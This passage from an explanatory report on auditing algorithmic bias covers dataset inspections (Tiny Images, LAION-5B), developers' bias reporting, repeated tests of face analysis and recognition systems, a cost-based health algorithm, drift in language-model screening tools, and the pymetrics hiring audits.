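The same could happen with AI. A recruiter might think a hiring tool has underrated an applicant. If the recruiter has to justify every departure from the tool's ranking to the manager who bought the tool, following the ranking is the safe choice, even if the ranking is biased. The recruiter would have more reason to think about each applicant if the manager instead asked for explanations of a sample of all decisions, including those that followed the tool. But a simulated meeting is very different from months of real hiring, so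 this is a reason to test such rules, not proof that they work.

Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* studied merit pay for almost 9,000 employees of one large private company. Women and members of under-represented groups were getting less than differences in performance or position could explain. Castilla presented these findings to nine senior people, including the chief executive, who decided in 2004 to make pay decisions more transparent and to hold people accountable for them. The gap then shrank, and a management researcher wrote in a blog post about the study, *Diversity, Transparency, and Accountability*, that it disappeared.

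Castilla's study resembles a successful audit. An outsider analysed the records, people with authority acted on the results, and a later analysis showed an improvement. But the study compared a single company before and after the changes, without random assignment, so something else that changed around 2004 could have narrowed the gap. Because the company introduced accountability and transparency together, the study also cannot show which mattered more.

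Such a gap can also close without employees being any better off. A manager who can no longer pay a woman less than a man with the same performance rating could give her a lower rating instead. An analysis that compares people with equal ratings would then show no gap. Nothing suggests that this happened at Castilla's company, but if an employer's final hiring decisions become fairer on paper, an AI auditor should still check the scores and qualifications that the comparison takes as given.

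Publicity alone may sometimes be enough to change people's decisions. In a 2007 study, *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers found that referees in the US professional basketball league called more fouls against players of another race. Discover's *Calling Foul on NBA Racism* reports that Black players received 0.12 to 0.20 more fouls per 48 minutes when all three referees were white than when all three were Black, an increase of 2.5% to 4.5%. Constant monitoring of the referees had not stopped the bias. Nobody could see a difference that small by watching a game. A company that reviews a hiring tool's recommendations one by one could miss a gap between groups for the same reason.

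The study received heavy media coverage in May 2007. Pope, Price and Wolfers later compared the seasons before and after the coverage. According to Brookings' *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, the bias had continued from 2003 to 2006, after the period of the original study, but was not apparent from 2007 to 2010. The league said it had not spoken to referees about the findings or changed their training or incentives.

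This was a natural experiment, not a randomised one, and it had no comparison group because every referee was exposed to the coverage at the same time. The early version of the paper said the most likely explanation was that referees had become aware of their bias and corrected it. The published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious, and adds that players may have adjusted their behaviour or that referees may have felt pressure from the league, regardless of what the league said.

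If awareness was the cause, the finding applies better to the people who use AI than to the systems. A recruiter who learns that a team's shortlists favour men can judge the next applicant differently, but a hiring model with fixed parameters will keep scoring applicants the same way until someone retrains it, adjusts its output or stops using it. Publicity about a biased model therefore has to persuade the developer or deployer to act. They may instead dispute that the model is biased, as Northpointe did when ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS.

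## Inspections of training data and developers' reports

The researchers who gave engineers flawed data had chosen the flaw themselves, but someone who inspects a real dataset has to find any flaws. Outsiders have found flaws in several large image datasets that their creators put online. Most leading companies keep their training data private, so the public has to rely on tests of the finished model and on what developers choose to report.

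### How to inspect a dataset

An image dataset usually pairs each picture with a label or caption, and a model learns to connect the two. The largest datasets are too big for anyone to look through, so auditors often start with a random sample. If a share p of n sampled items has some property, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. In a sample of 10,000 faces, half of them men's, the margin is about one percentage point whether the full dataset contains a million faces or a billion.

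A sample can easily miss rare material. If one image in a million is illegal, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. Auditors therefore search the whole dataset for particular words or for copies of known images. They can also read the full list of labels, which is usually much shorter than the list of pictures.

Counting groups takes more guesswork, because few datasets record people's gender or race. Auditors usually run software that detects faces and guesses each person's gender or race. To look for stereotypes, they check whether a group appears with a particular word or facial expression more often than expected from its overall share. For example, if 60% of the faces are men's, about 60% of the angry faces should be men's too.

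It also helps to find out where the pictures and labels came from, since other datasets may have used the same source. But a finished dataset does not show what its creators filtered out. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines this problem in DataComp, a dataset its creators filtered with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. If CLIP gives lower scores to good captions about some groups, the filter will remove more pictures of those groups.

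### Slurs in Tiny Images

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Tiny Images, a collection of about 79 million pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels. According to Biometric Update, they took more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a Princeton University database of English words, and ran an image search for each. The nouns served as labels, so the dataset included slurs from WordNet.

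*Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) examined the roughly 75,000 categories in an MIT image dataset and counted the pictures in some of the offensive ones. Gizmodo reports that one offensive label covered more than 1,750 pictures. Prabhu and Birhane recommended deleting the offensive categories. After the news site The Register told MIT about the findings, the dataset's creators withdrew the whole dataset.

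In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), the dataset's creators explained that people can struggle to recognise what such small pictures show, so checking by hand would not guarantee a clean dataset. It would also have taken one person about seven and a half years, at one second per picture and eight hours a day. The creators asked users to delete their copies.

Other datasets also used WordNet's labels. One was ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that helped start the current era of AI. ImageNet's own team had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of those 1,593 categories still present in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent.

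They also took a census of the people in a popular version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. One program detected 73,746 men, with an estimated average age of 33, and 26,840 women, with an estimated average age of 26. A second program found 35% more people in the training images but was also more prone to false alarms. Prabhu and Birhane themselves object to guessing gender from appearance, which they call scientifically flawed.

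The census was most useful for deciding where to look, since nobody could have checked all 1.2 million pictures by hand. Five categories, including bikinis and miniskirts, had a high share of women and high scores for sexual content. The researchers searched these by hand and confirmed about 60 images that were pornographic, exposed someone's private parts or came from voyeurs.

### From LAION-400M to LAION-5B

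LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-400M in 2021 and the much larger LAION-5B in 2022. Both are lists of links to pictures on the web, each with the caption from its web page. Developers used LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched all 414 million captions in the first dataset for three words. They counted how many of the matching entries also contained a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address, and checked whether LAION's filter had marked those entries as unsafe.

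| Search word | Matching entries | Share with a listed term | Of those, share that LAION's filter marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 9% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 10% |

These percentages are rough. The list of terms included "hot", and if the search matched parts of words, it would also have counted "photo" and "hotel". The table also has no words for comparison, such as "Latino" or "monk". But when the researchers entered ordinary words for women, including "aunty", on the dataset's search page, they got pictures from pornographic sites. LAION kept the dataset online and released one about 14 times as large the next year.

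*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examines whether LAION-5B contains a higher share of harmful text than the smaller LAION-400M. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and ran software that scores text for hatefulness, aggression and targeting of particular groups. The share of captions the software flagged was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. For hateful text alone, the rates were roughly 0.6% in LAION-400M and 0.7% in LAION-5B. Although these rates differ only slightly, the two billion English captions in LAION-5B would include about 14 million hateful ones, compared with 2.4 million in LAION-400M. One possible reason for the higher rate is that LAION had loosened the rule for how well a caption must fit its picture.

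The software measures hatefulness imperfectly. It gave a score of 0.90 out of 1 to a headline claiming that government spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call a political argument. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate alone, because the same software scored both.

LAION withdrew both datasets in December 2023, but it did so because of illegal content. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had started investigating that September after a tip from another researcher, according to Fortune (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that Thiel's study found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and that outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed images amount to one link in 5.8 million, so even a random sample of a million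 links would probably have missed them all. Thiel relied partly on hashes, digital fingerprints that identify copies of known images.

LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, and that the Observatory should have warned it first so that it could act sooner. This complaint is reasonable for dangerous material. However, if LAION read the published research, it had known about the misogynistic content since 2021 at the latest, and it had not withdrawn the data for that reason. Once images of child abuse were found, it had little legal choice.

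LAION released the cleaned version in August 2024 with 5.5 billion links. It compared the old dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without having to open them. It also removed 65 million entries that combined suspicious text with a very high score for sexual content. It removed 176 million entries for a stricter version. LAION's account describes no steps to address racist captions, stereotypes or unequal representation.

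Much of the imbalance remains in the cleaned version of LAION-5B. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) drew 1,004,277 links from that version, downloaded 464,161 images and found 79,902 usable faces. One program classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and another more than 70%. Both classified roughly 50% to 60% as white. The margin of sampling error was only about half a percentage point, so the difference in the gender results comes from the software. More than half of the links failed, and the images behind them may have differed from those downloaded.

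The same study found that men were over-represented among angry faces. Men and anger scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the strongest possible. For example, suppose that 60% of all faces are men's and 5% of all faces look angry. Angry men would make up 3% of all faces if gender and anger were unrelated, and 5% if the association were as strong as possible. With a score of 0.42, they would make up 3.84%, which is 42% of the way from 3% to 5%, so about 77% of the angry faces would be men's. But the program that judged expressions was right only 66% of the time on a standard test. If it tends to mistake men's neutral faces for angry ones, part of the measured association comes from its errors.

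### What happens after a withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset does not delete existing copies. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed two datasets that their creators had withdrawn in 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset for recognising celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC, which contained videos of people on Duke University's campus. The main objections had been to how the creators collected the images and how others used them, not to bias.

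The researchers sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. Among papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which scales up to roughly 270 and 365 uses that year. Some of the work in these papers was probably finished before the withdrawal, since papers take months to publish. But the original MS-Celeb-1M and five derived datasets containing its pictures were still available on file-sharing sites after the withdrawal.

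Users may also not have known that they should stop using the datasets. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over, and the DukeMTMC web page simply stopped working. MIT's request to delete Tiny Images was much clearer and may have worked better, but Peng and colleagues did not measure whether it did. They recommend that creators give their reasons, keep the notice and the licence online, and continue to monitor how people use the data. Conferences could also ask authors whether they have used a withdrawn dataset.

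Deleting the pictures in a dataset does not change models already trained on them. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the dataset was withdrawn. Microsoft had restricted the data to non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 repositories repeated the restriction.

ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to obtain until August 2024, eight months after the LAION-5B dataset was withdrawn. Stanford had identified that version as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was withdrawing the "tainted models".

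Removing a dataset can make bias harder to investigate. If a model stays in use after its training data disappears, an auditor who finds a problem can no longer trace it back to the data. LAION's approach of releasing a cleaned list avoids some of this problem, because anyone with an old copy can compare the two and delete whatever is missing from the new one.

### Datasheets and model cards

Creators of datasets and models can disclose problems themselves by publishing datasheets and model cards, which internal auditors may also ask a product team to write. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that creators answer a standard set of questions, such as why they made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. A model card lists a model's intended uses, known limitations and test results. A hospital could learn from a datasheet that a set of X-rays includes few patients over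 70, and decide not to use it for a geriatric ward.

Both documents are self-reports, and creators can report only what they have looked for. *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that finding bias often requires demographic labels, which creators may lack because of privacy rules. Creators also cannot foresee every use. LAION-5B came with the *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset*, but outsiders still found much that needed fixing. Prabhu and Birhane suggested adding a "dataset audit card" with measurements such as the estimated number, age and gender of the people in the pictures.

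Warnings can also come too late. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs for testing face recognition, was released in 2007. Its website did not add a disclaimer about the dataset's lack of diversity, which cautioned against using it to judge commercial products, until 2019. By then companies were its main public users. Of the 49 test results the site added after 2016, 41 came from commercial systems, according to Peng and colleagues.

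### What developers report about bias

The best evidence on what developers report comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source on seven subjects, giving 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without enough explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85%.

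| Subject | Developers' release reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 of 186 (67%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 (65%) |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) |
| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 171 (92%) |

Developers' averages on bias differed widely. Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, while Mistral averaged 0.27 over 11 releases and Alibaba 0 over 10.

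Reporting on bias has also become less detailed. Weighted by the number of releases in each quarter, the average score for bias reporting fell from 0.94 in 2022 to 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first three quarters of 2025. Quarterly averages vary widely because some quarters had only a few releases. The average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, which included only 11 releases. New developers who report little could explain part of the overall decline but not all of it, because Meta published detailed bias results for its early Llama models and only vague mentions of bias for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

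Across all seven subjects, developers' reports had an average score of 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. For bias, the odds of a higher score were about 38 times greater for an outsider's evaluation than for a developer's, in a statistical model that adjusted for the type of developer, the year and other factors.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for terms such as "bias" and "stereotype", so an outside paper that ignored bias would not have counted against outsiders, whereas a developer's report that ignored it scored 0. The average bias score was about 0.7 across all 186 release reports, but about 2.1 among the 61 that reported anything on bias. Developers who write about bias therefore often give concrete results, and the bigger problem is that most developers write nothing about it. The scores also measure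 how fully a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are, and a company may have done careful tests that it never published.

Interviews with ten representatives of commercial and non-profit developers suggest some reasons. One said that bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said that bias depends so much on context that no suitable tests exist. The interviewees said that companies pay more attention to toxic output, partly because it is easier to define and more likely to embarrass them. One said that developers often run evaluations only if these help to sell the product, affect business results or are legally required. Small developers may also lack the staff. Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common each reason is, but several of these developers evidently see bias testing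 as optional.

### What outsiders can still inspect

Outsiders can test the outputs of any model they can use, but few developers let them see the training data. LAION points out that people can download Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models, but not the data used to train them. Outside testing also concentrates on popular systems from the United States and China, so less prominent models may get no scrutiny at all.

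Open datasets allow much more thorough inspections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in the entire dataset instead of a sample, and makes the labels public so that others can study how the dataset's biases pass into models. It also discusses evidence from OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION's data. Training on two billion pictures instead of LAION-400M doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their racial skew. Researchers could make this comparison only because they knew which data each model had learned from.

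An outsider testing a closed model might find that nearly all its pictures of chief executives show men, but could not tell whether the training pictures, a filter or some later adjustment caused this. The outsider could examine Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that LAION used for its links and OpenAI used for GPT-3. That would give some idea of the raw material, but would not show what a particular company kept.

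Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can give an authoritative account of where their data came from. They want governments to require more disclosure, and suggest legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith. Developers currently publish dataset documentation less often than model cards, probably because they worry about revealing that they used data unlawfully. LAION's experience is unlikely to reassure them. It had to withdraw its dataset because outsiders could search it, while a company that kept the same images private would not have faced such a search.

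## Repeated tests of deployed systems

Outsiders can check whether a company has fixed a biased system by running the same test again and comparing the results, without access to the training data. A second test can also reveal that someone has reversed a fix, or that the system the first auditor examined no longer exists.

### Face analysis before and after publicity

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and together their members had a wide range of skin colours. Women with darker skin made up 21% of the test set, compared with 4% of an existing US government set.

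A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. They then compared four groups, divided by skin tone and gender, because the overall error rate can be low even when one group's is high. Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of all the faces but 20.8% of the darker-skinned women's, which accounted for about 70% of its errors.

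Poor photographs could have caused some of this, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper ones. The researchers therefore looked separately at South Africa's parliament, which had consistent photographs and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. Every mistake Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

The companies received the results in December 2017, and the press reported them in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test that August on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

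| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions by then. IBM took 66 days and the other two about 190.

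Publicity probably explains much of this improvement. Amazon and Kairos were about as bad in 2018 as the other companies had been in 2017, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, for example, it would have fallen by nearly 19 points without an audit, slightly more than IBM's did. The researchers also chose the two companies deliberately rather than at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and so already knew about the problem.

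Amazon's later results strengthen the case. The company updated its software after the second audit publicised Amazon's results. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several companies on a different set of faces and found a gap between the best and worst groups of only 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 points for Microsoft. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. The new faces make it less likely that companies had simply tuned their products to the parliamentarians' photographs. However, Amazon and Microsoft did better at guessing gender than at the other tasks in the test, and *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicise.

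A company that repeats an audit itself can get a very different result. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses with a confidence score of at least 99%.

These figures do not measure harm, because the audits did not cover how customers used the software. Police do not arrest people because software misclassified their gender. The greater danger comes from face recognition, which is used to check whether two photographs show the same person.

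### Official tests of face recognition

Since 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of face recognition systems for differences between demographic groups. A false positive matches photographs of two different people, which can make an innocent person a suspect. A false negative fails to match two photographs of the same person, which might hold up a traveller at a passport gate. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting or a badly placed camera can cause false negatives. False positive rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, for example because the training data included too few people from one group.

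The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's results up to March 2025. Among the ten best systems, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The best system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

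The most extreme ratios are unreliable because there is less data on narrow groups. Wrongly labelled photographs can also look like false matches, and may be more common in some countries than others. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the racial difference in practice is closer to 1.5 times, though the company has an interest in a low figure.

Because NIST tests successive versions under the same conditions, its results also show whether companies improve. Eight of the companies behind the 20 best systems had submitted at least four versions. Some had substantially reduced their bias within two or three years. Others had become more accurate for everyone, while the ratio of error rates between groups stayed the same or grew. For example, if error rates of 4% and 2% fall to 1% and 0.5%, the gap shrinks from two percentage points to half a point, but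 one group still has twice the error rate of the other. That may hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but it matters more when police search with blurred surveillance pictures, where errors of every kind are much more common.

The same chief scientist said that NIST's tests had helped the company find and reduce racial differences. Gaps are also narrowing in the newest programs that estimate people's ages, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

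Better test results do not guarantee fewer wrongful arrests. If police use a more accurate system much more often, they may make more mistakes in total. The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after a system matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Police also steered the victim towards identifying him. A fairer algorithm would not have improved the picture or the way police handled the victim's identification.

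Police in the United Kingdom reversed a fix for bias in their facial recognition system. They use the system to search more than 19 million custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect. By 2022, tests by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had found that false matches were more common for women. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 of a review by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The review had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

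The police chiefs' council responded by raising the similarity score a photograph needed before the system would suggest it as a match. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

The Laboratory published test results in December 2025. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that at a low setting the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return false matches in 4 searches if the people were white and in 550 if they were Black. Police run about 25,000 searches of all kinds a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO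 Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had not known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. A regulator that doesn't know about a bias cannot hold anyone accountable for it or object when police undo the remedy.

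The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and expected to introduce it in 2026. How reassuring that is depends partly on the size of the test. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

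Researchers and the manufacturer worked together on a fix for the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score had measured medical need equally well for everyone.

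Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but the health system will spend $10,000 on the white patient next year and $7,000 on the Black patient, who has less access to care. An algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the white patient higher. If the hospital offers extra help to patients with predicted costs above $8,000, only the white patient gets it.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports the study's estimate that a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, that means 465 Black patients instead of 177. Unless the programme grew, 288 other patients would lose their places, so a hospital that adopts the fairer target may face complaints from people who did well under the old one.

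Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. This check was important because, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the results might not have applied elsewhere.

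The company and the researchers then tried other targets. A version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This is good evidence that the developer could fix the problem without collecting new kinds of data. But they tested the revised algorithm on patient records, so the result does not show how many hospitals adopted it or whether more Black patients received care because of it. Answering those questions would take enrolment and health records from hospitals before and after they switched.

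The manufacturer also cooperated with the researchers, whereas the face analysis case involved public pressure. The researchers could offer an explanation and a workable alternative as well as evidence of a gap.

The algorithm could have passed a test of its cost predictions every year. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to record who chose a system's target, which alternatives they considered and why the target is a fair stand-in for the real goal. This record would bring the decision to the auditor's attention, though it would not force anyone to choose well.

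### Models that change after the audit

A system can be retested only if it still exists. Many organisations now build tools on language models rented from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, and the provider can alter or withdraw a model at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how this affects audit results.

Facchini asked language models to act as the screening tool of an investment fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each name suggested a gender and one of six origins, and the university was either an elite one, such as Harvard, or a less prestigious one in the same country, such as the University of Utah. Each model judged each of the 216 resulting combinations 25 times.

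The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. The second, a year later, tested the only one of those still available, newer models from the same four providers, and one model from Anthropic. A third round in October 2026 added five more pitches. In total, the models made 248,400 decisions over 13 months.

Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 tests that used the original pitch. In October 2026 the difference was statistically significant for 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, because investors may have good economic reasons to value an elite degree. The preference is useful here because it was large and common enough to follow over time. The models also gave women slightly more money than men in every test that used the original pitch.

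The preference for elite universities persisted, but most of the models did not:

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available a year later, with a different pattern of results. OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026. |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026. |
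| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The company hosting it withdrew it in May 2026 from the service Facchini had used. |

Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 with identical prompts in 2025 and 2026, but the average advantage it gave founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the changes were too large to put down to chance, but no single change was statistically significant when Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for testing several differences at once. An auditor's main finding about universities would still have been roughly right a year later, but the finding about French names might not have been.

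DeepSeek's newer model still favored founders from elite universities, but in a different way. It funded them 33 percentage points more often than other founders, compared with 7 points for the old model. Among founders who received money, however, the difference in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have concluded that the model had become much fairer.

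The choice of statistic mattered for Mistral too. The average difference fell from €24,084 to €19,691. But Facchini's main measure divides this difference by the standard deviation of the amounts, and the standard deviation fell more sharply, from about €106,000 to €39,000. On that measure, the preference more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. Both results are correct, so a regulator that tracks bias over time would need to decide in advance which measure to use.

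The study has important gaps. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name. Each 2026 model had at most one repeat test, which makes it hard to separate real changes from ordinary variation. For instance, the preference in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and it is unclear whether that change lasted. The task was also a simulation, with no real fund or founders.

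Company documents provide evidence, independent of these statistics, that audited models disappear. Facchini read the documents of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for the kind of model Facchini had audited but gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one model to a newer one, and announced this in its online change log. A company that kept using the old name could have missed the change.

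Facchini proposes that organisations repeat an audit when the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. An annual rule, like the one New York City applies to hiring tools, could leave an employer relying for months on an audit of a model that no longer exists. A retirement notice or a redirection to another model would trigger a new audit. Providers would have to announce changes in advance and identify the model version in every response. Organisations that run a model on their own computers would need this less, because they decide when it changes.

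Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a group, since the preference appeared in nearly all of them. An employer could learn from such an audit what to look for in the next model, but would still need to test that model because the preference varied so much in size and form.

A rule based only on announced changes would miss unannounced ones. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its computing infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's answers. Such a change might have affected GPT-4.1. An organisation would still need to run a large, fixed set of test cases regularly. Even with 5,400 decisions in each round, Facchini could reliably detect only changes of about 0.10 or more in the preference for elite universities, roughly the size of the change in GPT-4.1. A monthly check with a few dozen invented applicants would probably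 have missed that change.

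## Independent checks of systems that had passed a review

Outsiders can seldom compare a favourable review of an AI system with its effects on people. They have done so for the hiring system of the vendor pymetrics and the advertising system of Meta, which owns Facebook. Each company had paid for an outside review, and independent researchers later measured the results for job applicants or users.

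### How pymetrics tests its models

The pymetrics tool screens job applicants using at least 12 short online games rather than their CVs. The games are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. At least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the staff.

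If most of those staff are white, the model could learn to favour ways of playing that are more common among white people. So before releasing any model, pymetrics runs it on a separate, demographically balanced set of past players, typically more than 10,000, and calculates the impact ratio. If the ratio falls below four-fifths, pymetrics rebuilds or abandons the model. A white paper from pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to safety-testing a new car before anyone drives it.

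In 2020 pymetrics hired researchers from Northeastern University to check whether this process worked as described. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit", because the company gives outsiders access but does not choose their tests. The audit had more safeguards than most commissioned audits. Pymetrics paid the university the full amount, as a grant, before seeing any findings. The auditors published the contract and the budget, and kept their tests secret from the company. They could publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem.

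The auditors examined the code behind seven models that pymetrics had built for clients, along with the full data for one of them. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or gender to score applicants. The auditors also gave the code manipulated staff data, as a dishonest client might, and could not get a biased model past the test. The software did not prevent employees from skipping the test, but they had to fill in a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a colleague had to review it before the model was released.

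In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit", subject to some limits. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women, and they did not study whether the games predict job performance. The most important omission turned out to be the checks that pymetrics ran on models already in use. They confirmed that models had to pass a test on past players, but did not look at how the applicants for any actual job had fared.

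A short description of an audit can easily omit that distinction. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics said the company had hired the team to ensure that its tests had no disparate impact on race or gender.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the applicants themselves. pymetrics voluntarily gave the researchers its records, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because the average position attracted about 2,400 applications and a manager was unlikely to read those the model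 had not recommended.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
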